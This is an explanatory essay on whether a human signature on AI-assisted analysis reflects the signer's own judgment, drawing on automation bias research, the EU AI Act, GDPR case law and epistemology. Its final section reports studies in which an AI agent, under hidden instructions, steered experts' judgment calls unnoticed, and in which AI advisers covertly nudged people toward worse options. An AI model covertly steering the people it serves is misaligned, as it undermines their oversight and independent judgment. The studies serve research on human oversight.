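# Whose reasoning is it when a human signs off on model-assisted analysis?

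## What is a human signature on AI-assisted analysis meant to show?

Sign-off is a person's formal approval of an analysis or a decision. Accountants and engineers have long signed off on work that colleagues prepared, and organisations now do the same with work that an AI model helped to prepare. They treat the signature as evidence that a person judged the model's analysis rather than merely passing it on. Legislators make a similar assumption when they require human oversight of AI systems. But a signature records only the approval, not how carefully the person examined the analysis.

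For example, a director at a regional health authority might ask an analyst whether a programme of nurse visits has reduced the number of patients who return to hospital within a month of discharge. The analyst gives the question and the hospital records to a model. The model removes duplicate records, drops patients with no discharge date, picks a comparison group from a neighbouring district, chooses a statistical method and drafts a conclusion that the visits cut readmissions by about a tenth and the authority should extend them. The analyst reads the draft, looks over the tables, softens two sentences and signs. She is the reviewer, the person who examines and approves the model-assisted analysis.

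### What the analyst may be claiming

A person who signs AI-assisted analysis may be promising to answer for the result. She may also be reporting that a second check took place, or that she herself made the choices in the study that depend on values or experience. People tend to treat these claims as one, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

A person can promise to answer for a result without thinking about the analysis, as a minister answers for files she has never opened. The promise is still useful, because the director knows whom to call and the analyst has a reason to take care. But it also gives the analyst a reason to agree with the model. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.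 An analyst who approves a wrong draft can say she did what the tool recommended, but if she overrules the tool when it was right, the mistake is hers alone.

A person who had little control can also be held responsible. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted her distraction but also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was supervising the car.

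A reviewer who claims to have checked the work is making a factual claim, and the check is worth something only if it could have led the reviewer to refuse to sign. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 analyses (the numbers here are invented). A reviewer who goes back to the records and catches 8 of the 10 mistakes lets 2 bad reports through, while one who catches only 2 because the draft already looked right lets 8 through. Every report that reaches the director is signed in either case, so he can't tell from the signature how well the work was checked.

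The nurse-visit study also involved judgment calls, which are choices between defensible options that the evidence does not settle. They have no ground truth, or known correct answer, to check against. The model compared the patients with those of a neighbouring district, but it could have used the same district a year earlier. It could count patients who died within the month as failures or exclude them from the sample. The data also can't settle whether a cut of a tenth justifies the cost. An experienced analyst might know that the neighbouring district opened a clinic last spring, which would make it a poor comparison. But she might also verify every calculation and never notice that the comparison group was a choice. The EDPS makes the general point that a recommendation often reflects intermediate decisions the system made before a person saw it.

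Philosophers disagree about what makes a conclusion a person's own. As a working definition, a judgment is independent if it would have been different had the evidence been different, whatever the model recommended. An analyst judging independently would have refused to sign the model's conclusion that the visits worked if the hospital records had shown no effect.

### Automation bias, anchoring and the monitor's job

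Psychologists have found two reasons to doubt that she would. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Our analyst would make this error if she overlooked that nearly all the dropped patients came from one hospital, a fact missing from the model's output. In an error of commission, a person acts on the aid's wrong advice although better information is available, as she would if she approved the headline figure while a table in the appendix contradicted it.

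*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the founding experiment on automation bias. Participants monitored gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some participants also had the help of a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the computer did better at the monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when their training and the gauges in front of them contradicted it. An analyst usually has to do hours of work before she can contradict a model, so it would be surprising if she found it easier than they did.

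Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a first value or proposal when making a later judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They spun the wheel in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

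Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks the work. The analyst might rerun the whole study, get a reduction of a fiftieth, suspect a mistake, adjust her method, and stop looking once her figure is close to the model's tenth. But a reviewer who ends up near the model's estimate hasn't necessarily been anchored. The wheel of fortune's number carried no information about the United Nations, so people were wrong to move towards it at all. A model's estimate usually is informative, and a sensible person should often move towards it.

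Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator gets an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, plus the job of watching the machine. But the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, who cannot follow its calculations as it makes them and can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge concluded: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." She added that people cannot watch a display attentively for long when little happens on it, and that operators who no longer do a task by hand lose the skill they would need to take it over.

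Plant operators work under time pressure, but an analyst's report can wait a week while someone rebuilds the comparison group from the raw records. If the analyst has only twenty minutes to do this, that is her employer's decision. Analysts can also lose skill as operators do, and that is harder to avoid. An analyst who has let a model clean her data for two years may no longer have a feel for what bad data look like.

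### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act mentions this problem by name. It sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, mainly those for listed uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and safety components of regulated products. A report on nurse visits would probably fall outside these requirements, but the Act is still the most explicit attempt so far to write into law what a human overseer should be able to do.

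*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Paragraph 4(b) adds that they must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. It calls this tendency automation bias and gives particular attention to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, Article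 14 requires that people be able to check the output, but does not require a second check.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of the harmonised standards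 for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard that explains what "enabling awareness" involves.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty will be easy to apply even once in force. To their knowledge, it is the first rule of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, so courts have no earlier case to reason from. The duty also falls on, at best, only one of the right parties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness and the consequences of a mistake, which the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, because Article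 14 demands effective oversight and a warning with no effect can't satisfy it. They also think deployers share the duty, because Article 26 obliges them to assign competent and trained people. Both readings seem reasonable, but no court can test either before the end of 2027.

Proof is the harder problem. Awareness is an inner state, and although courts do establish inner states such as intent, they would have little evidence to use here. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself count as evidence that the duty was not met, but a single approval will rarely show that it occurred. If our analyst signs off a wrong figure, she may have deferred to the model, adopting its conclusion because the model gave it, or she may equally have checked the figure and made an honest mistake. Psychologists detect the bias across many decisions, usually in experiments,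 and recreating a workplace as an experiment for one lawsuit would cost too much. A standard test might help one day, but the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, is a discouraging precedent because researchers still dispute how well it predicts what people do. The remaining option is expert testimony, in which a psychologist examines the records for signs of inattention, for example in the time stamps.

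To call a decision biased, one also has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider declares its system fair as long as it selects candidates from a minority group at a rate at least 80% of that for the best-performing group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. An overseer might still judge the process fair because the difference is only one person, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If she approves the shortlist, it is unclear whether she was biased towards the machine or used the discretion that the law wants her to use. The same difficulty would arise with the nurse-visit study's comparison group, and with judgment calls generally.

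The Act also mentions only the tendency to rely on a system too much, not too little, although a wrongly rejected recommendation can hurt an applicant just as badly. A provider could technically meet the duty by making overseers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to tolerate human error so long as power does not shift to the machine. If so, that choice protects human authority more than judgment. A reviewer who sends back every tenth report out of habit looks independent, but she is no more guided by the evidence than one who approves everything.

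They also point to a gap. A provider may conclude, by its own assessment, that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk. One ground for this is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The promise of human review can therefore help exempt a system from Article 14. The exemption sets no standard for that review, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that the system had not swayed the reviewer.

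### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them with safeguards, or when the person consents. Because of the word "solely", an obvious way around the restriction is to have an employee approve each result, so that a person makes the final decision.

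The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and passes the score to lenders. It argued that it took no decisions, because any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score, the National Law Review reported. The Court disagreed, observing that too low a score leads "in almost all cases" to refusal of the loan, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Producing the score therefore counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Michalsons. The case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to determine whether a German exemption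 permits such scoring. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. A later proposal to weaken Article 22 had disappeared from a draft that EU member states were discussing in spring 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi.

On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision counts as automated under the GDPR if the automated result was decisive for it, even where the responsible person had full power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore train its loan officers thoroughly about automation bias, meet every duty under the AI Act, and still be part of an automated decision under the GDPR.

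The Court's approach has a practical advantage over a duty of awareness, since it requires checking how closely outcomes follow scores, and nobody has to establish what the loan officer was thinking. But close agreement has more than one explanation. The EDPS mentions an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As is often true of records of real approvals, that figure could come from officers who never thought about the cases or from officers who thought hard about every case and found the system nearly always right.

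### What oversight needs, according to the EDPS

The EDPS paper goes further than either law in describing what a reviewer needs, though it offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful only if a person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs at the end. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and apply the same safeguards as if the system ran by itself.

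It adopts four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024. The reviewer must have the means to intervene and access to the information she needs to evaluate the output. She must also have agency, meaning she can overrule the system in practice as well as on paper, and fitting intentions, meaning she is trying to catch errors and prevent harm. For the health authority's analyst, meeting these conditions depends on fairly ordinary things, such as whether she can open the code and the raw records, and whether her director would accept a report two weeks late because she wanted another comparison group.

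Organisations have often failed on agency and intentions while formally providing the rest. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many cases and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system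 designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An analyst who has the records, the time and her director's backing can judge the report, but she may still sign it after reading only the summary. For tasks with no clear ground truth, the EDPS adds that the organisation must give the reviewer criteria for a good decision. In the nurse-visit study, the health authority would have to decide in advance what makes a fair comparison group and how large an effect is worth paying for. If nobody decides this, the model's draft will still contain an answer to both questions.

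## What would make the signed conclusion the reviewer's own?

Suppose the health authority gives the draft on nurse visits to three analysts, who review it separately and all sign it. Suppose also that the draft is right that the visits cut readmissions by about a tenth.

Farah spent two weeks with the hospital records and reached her own estimate of a tenth before she opened the draft. Peter opened the draft with no opinion. He suspected that the nurses had visited healthier patients, so he compared patients with similar admission histories, then left out one hospital at a time to see whether the result depended on any single one. The effect held up, which convinced him. Gail read the summary. It seemed plausible, the tables were tidy, and the model's last few reports had been fine.

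The director gets the same signature from each reviewer. Whether the conclusion is also the reviewer's own depends on which of at least four tests one applies. The origin test is who thought of the conclusion first. The counterfactual test is whether the reviewer would have signed the opposite conclusion if the model had produced an argument for it. The basis test is which reasons now support the reviewer's belief, and the defence test is how well the reviewer can answer new objections.

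| Test | Farah | Peter | Gail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Counterfactual | Probably passes | Passes on the calculations, may fail on judgment calls | Fails |
| Basis | Passes if she still relies on her own analysis | Passes if he relies on his checks | Fails: she relies on the model's record |
| Defence | Passes | Passes | Fails unless the model helps her |

### Who thought of it first

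The easiest test to apply is whether the reviewer came up with the conclusion, since a dated note can settle it. Peter fails this test, although he understands the report better than many people understand conclusions they thought of themselves. The test also implies that most of what anyone knows is not their own, because they learned it from others.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. It reported how often a beam of high-energy light produced charmed particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something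 without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

His argument also helps Gail. He argued that a person has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons for it, even if she couldn't follow those reasons herself. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, so thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Hardwig was writing about human experts, but if the model is right more often than Gail would be on her own, her belief that the visits worked may be rational too.

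The director wanted more than a rational belief, though. Hardwig held that reasons like Gail's are evidence that someone else knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself. The director trusts the report because Gail signed it, and Gail trusts it because the model wrote it, so he could have trusted the model directly without her review.

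### Would the reviewer have signed the opposite?

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second person's agreement is worth something. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who wonders whether the guru is right learns nothing from the number of followers. Goldman called a follower of this kind a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who is as likely to agree with the leader when the leader is wrong as when he is right. If H is the claim, G is the guru's believing it and F is the follower's believing it, then

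P(F | G and H) = P(F | G and not H).

The follower's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Even a reviewer who approved 80% of drafts at random would be a non-discriminating reflector, because he would be as likely to approve a false conclusion as a true one.

Gail fits the description, because she would also have signed if the model had written, with equally tidy tables, that the visits made no difference. Jérémie Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, similarly defines a rubber stamp as approval that "would have said yes regardless".

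Goldman also held that a follower's agreement does count if he listens to the leader's reasons, thinks of objections the leader never considered, and accepts the claim only once he has answered them. Such a person learned of the claim from the leader but was in a position to reject it. Peter's worry about healthier patients put him in that position, because if the worry had been justified, he would have found out.

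Farah's position is less secure than it looks, since people who reach a conclusion first do not always stick to it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. They became more accurate in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one in the other 38. If the model's output had indicated that the visits had no effect, Farah might have decided that she had made a mistake. Nobody can tell from this report, because the model's conclusion matched hers.

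Peter is most likely to fail the counterfactual test where the evidence doesn't settle which choice is right. Suppose the model had taken its comparison group from the same district a year earlier instead of from the neighbouring one, and had found a reduction of one-twentieth. Peter would have tested that draft just as carefully, found nothing wrong and signed it. Both comparisons are defensible, so he would not have made an error in either case. But the comparison the model favoured would have determined which figure reached the director. Peter can therefore pass the test on questions that have a correct answer and fail it on judgment calls, even if he checks both with equal care.

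### What the belief rests on

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Ye gives an example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Two students, Anna and Barry, have done exceptionally well in a course, and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry believes it because he hopes so. They have the same evidence, but only Anna's belief rests on it. Gail is like Barry, except that her belief comes from trust rather than hope. She could have opened every record that Peter opened, but her belief doesn't depend on any of them.

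A belief can also acquire a new basis after a person forms it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The rope supports the plant no matter who hung it or what held it up before. Peter got the idea from the draft but now believes it because of his checks, so he can fail on origin and still pass on basis. Farah would pass on origin but fail on basis if she has come to doubt her own analysis and now believes the figure mainly because the model produced it too.

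Peter's checks may also have been sound but made no difference to what he believed. Keith Lehrer invented a case like this in 1971. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the evidence shows that he committed seven of them. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence to the same conclusion. He can see that it is sound, but he wants so badly to believe that one man committed all eight murders that the argument alone could never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know, through the argument, that his client was innocent of the eighth. Goldman disagreed, because he thought the belief is not justified if the lawyer holds it only because of the cards.

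Theories of basing disagree about such cases. On causal theories, a reason must produce or sustain the belief in the right way, while on doxastic theories it is enough that the person regards it as a good reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason.

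The dispositional account is the most useful for sign-off because it points to something that could happen. Suppose Peter discovers next week that a coding error spoiled his comparison of similar patients. If he reopens the report, his belief rested at least partly on the comparison; if he lets the report stand because the model got a tenth anyway, it didn't. He would have passed on a doxastic theory in either case, as long as he thought well of the comparison when he signed, which seems too generous to someone whose job was to check. But Peter may not know in advance which he would do, since people can be mistaken about which of their reasons a belief rests on.

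### Answering new objections

The director can't see what Peter's belief is based on, but he can ask Peter questions. Bondy mentions another account of basing, which appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. Suppose the director asks whether a mild winter might explain the fall in readmissions. Farah and Peter can reply that the neighbouring district had the same winter and no such fall. Gail would have to ask the model. It would probably give her a good answer, which she could pass on as her own, so the director would have to question her when she can't use the model.

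Even then, a good defence doesn't prove that the reviewer had good grounds when she signed. Gail might think of the neighbouring district only while defending her conclusion. Lumbroso warns that people who justify a decision afterwards, to an audience whose expectations they know, may rationalise it. He would rather have each important choice recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. Peter, for instance, could have written down that he would reject the figure if the effect disappeared among patients with similar histories.

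A reviewer can also have good grounds for a conclusion but defend it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they still seem justified in believing it. A year from now, Farah may be in the same position with half of her analysis.

How much the director learns from the answers depends on whether he can follow them. Goldman distinguished direct from indirect justification. In direct justification, a listener can judge an argument's premises and how well they support its conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener can only infer from the speaker's performance that she probably knows her subject. Goldman thought performance could be legitimate evidence, such as when one expert rebuts all her opponent's points and the opponent rebuts none of hers. But he warned against relying on quick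 and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce those too.

Peter ran the same risk when he read the draft. If the records convinced him, his reasons are about nurse visits. But he may actually have been persuaded by how fluently the model answered his queries, in which case his reasons are about the model and his position is more like Gail's than he thinks.

### Being responsible without having judged

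Gail may still be fully responsible for her signature. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argue in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their book on moral responsibility, that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that leads to it, such as practical reasoning, is their own and moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism becomes their own through a history of taking responsibility. Fischer (2006) summarises this history in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*: people learn as they grow up that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results.

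By this standard, Gail's habit of signing tidy drafts is probably hers. Nobody imposed it on her, and she knows the director will hold her to the result. The habit responds to some reasons, since she would drop it if the model began making obvious mistakes, but it doesn't respond to reasons that bear on nurse visits. She is answerable for having signed, but that doesn't mean she judged what she signed.

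Fischer also argues that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose the director had secretly decided to force Peter to sign if he hesitated, and Peter, unaware of this, signed because his checks had satisfied him. On Fischer's view, Peter is still responsible for the signature, because what matters is how he actually came to sign. But the arrangement is useless as a check, because the director would have got a signed report whatever Peter found.

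### Deferring to a machine that is right

If the report is correct and Gail was rational to trust the model, it can be hard to see what she did wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues try to explain it. They think deference may be rational when a system reliably and greatly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. They criticize what they call strong automation bias, in which a person has noticed evidence against a recommendation and follows it anyway.

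In one example, a radiologist's software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily for years, and he knows both are warning signs. He still discharges the patient because he trusts the software more than his own judgment.

One complaint is that the radiologist has lost some of his autonomy because he acts against his own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument is weaker if he was unsure, because an unsure person can reasonably trust a reliable system more than himself. In that case, the problem arises only over time, if he keeps deferring to the system and his trust never falls no matter how many errors he sees. They also blame employers, because staff who must write a long justification every time they disagree with the system may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

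The other complaint is about what the radiologist owes the patient. Anyone who makes a decision that could do someone grave harm should be able to justify it by the facts of the case. "The system is usually right" doesn't do this, because it is a fact about the system, which the hospital could have told the patient without a radiologist. Jovchevski and colleagues say that he may follow the recommendation, but he must keep "deliberative ownership" of the decision by reflecting critically on it first. Peter did this, and he didn't need to have thought of the conclusion himself.

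The argument applies less clearly to a correct report. Jovchevski and colleagues develop it for people who override contrary evidence, and of the pathologists' 67 changes of mind they count only the 38 harmful ones as automation bias. Yet the pathologists may have had the same reasons for the 29 changes that turned out well. If deference is wrong because of the kind of reason a person acts on, a lucky outcome doesn't make it right. Suppose Gail had noticed that nearly all the dropped patients came from one hospital, assumed there was a good reason for it, and signed. Even if the gap turned out to be harmless, she couldn't explain to a patient why it had been safe to ignore.

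In the story as told, Gail noticed nothing because she barely looked. Jovchevski and colleagues would call that negligence if contrary evidence had been available to her, and they think the argument about duty applies to negligence only "to some extent". The duty is also weaker for a report on nurse visits than for a diagnosis, since no single patient's life depends on the report. The complaint about duty is still the better of the two for thinking about sign-off, because Gail was there to give reasons about the case and had none, regardless of how her trust in the model affected her.

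### If the reasoning belongs to the person and the tool together

All of these tests assume that one can separate the reviewer from the model. In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the skull. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in the notebook where he writes everything he needs to remember. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other parts. On this view, asking whether the finding belongs to Peter or to the model is like asking whether a long division belongs to the person or to the pencil and paper.

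This is a fair description of a lot of real work. Imagine that Peter had spent the afternoon going back and forth with the model. He asked for a different grouping, and the model ran it. He spotted an odd hospital, the model suggested why it was odd, and he thought of a way to find out. No one could honestly divide the result between them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "midtended cognition" for work with generative AI that falls between creation a person steers from within and processes that extend beyond the person. Hardwig's "we know" would also fit, if a model can be one of the "we".

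Gail's case fits the theory less well. Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, has it at hand, and automatically endorses what he finds in it. He had also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. Gail had never seen the finding about nurse visits before the model produced it.

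The condition of automatic endorsement causes the most trouble for sign-off, because it helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind but is something a reviewer must avoid. The more completely the model becomes part of Gail's thinking, the less the director can learn from her signature about the model's work, because if she and the model are one thinker, that thinker both wrote and approved the report.

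A defender of the extended mind could answer that single thinkers often check their own work, as when someone adds up a column of figures twice. That is true, and a thinker made up of Peter and the model would catch more mistakes than one made up of Gail and the model. But the director can only find out which kind he has by asking what Peter or Gail would have done with a wrong draft, which requires separating the person from the tool again.

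## Do experts make the judgment calls when an AI agent does the analysis?

Peter tested the model's draft carefully, but he might have signed a report with a different comparison group just as readily. His director can't find out, because Peter saw only one draft. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different people different advice and comparing how they use it.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested the assumption that experts who hand their work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. On each judgment call, a coin flip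 determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdagdelen was in its fellows programme.

### The farm study

Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidised an optional advisory service for its members and had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Participants received the farms' records and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

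The experts had to make four analytical choices to reach the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
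| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A cooperative that cares about its typical member would count every farm equally, while one that cares about the total harvest would give large farms more weight. The board can't use statistics to decide which of these to care about. Choosing a comparison method is more technical. Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with the others after allowing for recorded differences between them, so its result is misleading if the enrolled farms were better run in ways that nobody recorded. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed, and its result is misleading if the groups were already changing at different rates.

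*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the study, reports that the task took about an hour and that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to argue for on each decision. They also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. No participant suspected that the agent's positions were set in advance.

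### Why flip a coin?

Most research on reliance compares advice with ground truth. People over-rely if they accept wrong advice and under-rely if they reject right advice, but neither term applies to the weighting of farms, which has no ground truth. Counting how often participants agreed with the agent would not be enough either, because an analyst and an agent may independently prefer difference-in-differences for the same good reasons.

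The coin flip solves this problem because it has no connection with the farms or with what a participant already believes. On average, the people whose agent leaned towards option A are like the people whose agent leaned towards option B. If the first group chooses A more often, the lean must have caused the difference, apart from chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this difference the flip rate:

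flip rate = P(chooses A | agent leans to A) − P(chooses A | agent leans to B).

Suppose 70% of analysts would count every farm equally if left to themselves (the number is invented). If they judge independently, 70% will count farms equally under either lean, and the flip rate is zero. If they always defer to the agent, 100% will do so under one lean and none under the other, and the flip rate is 100 percentage points. Analysts who judge independently will still match the agent's lean half the time, whatever they prefer, because the coin decides the lean.

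### How often participants followed the lean

Participants went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, and the flip rate was 72 points. The two figures describe the same result. If nobody chose an option merely to contradict the agent, then in 72% of decisions participants would have taken whichever side the agent argued for, and in the other 28% they would have made the same choice either way. A coin flip decided the agent's lean, which happened to match the participant's choice in half of that 28%. This adds 14 points to the 72 and gives 86%.

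By the counterfactual test, about seven in ten of these choices were not the participant's own. The calculation can't show which ones, because each participant saw only one lean on each decision.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side. People sometimes change their minds during an analysis anyway, but switching was 53 percentage points more common when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

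The agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position on 77% of the decisions, and Herdagdelen and colleagues think many participants had not yet formed one. On 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen sees this as anchoring and compares the agent to a colleague who names the first figure in a meeting. That fits the order of events, but the agent also gave reasons for its position, so some participants may have adopted its view because the reasons were good.

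But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It didn't need to deceive anyone. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. The 233 participants considered everyday matters such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Preferences for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most people still called the advisers helpful. The percentages in the two experiments measure different things, so they don't show that honest advice is more powerful. Sabour and Liu's participants could also, in principle,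 have noticed the bad advice because one option was best, whereas the farm analysts had no wrong answer to notice.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's influence looks much weaker on the fifth decision, whether to roll out the service or discontinue it. The agent's lean shifted recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 7 times in 100, and researchers conventionally want fewer than 5. Herdagdelen and colleagues also checked whether the agent could get participants to recommend against their own estimate, for instance to roll out a service whose measured benefit fell short of the board's threshold. It raised the chance of this by 23 points, which was not statistically significant either (p = 0.110). These results don't rule out an effect on recommendations, because each participant made only one recommendation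 but four analytical choices, which gave the study less chance of detecting an effect on the recommendation.

The experts had little left to decide when they came to the recommendation, even though they seemed to have left only the technical details to the agent. They already had an estimate from the analysis, and the board had told them how large a gain it wanted. An analyst with an estimate of 6%, for example, mostly had to compare it with the board's target.

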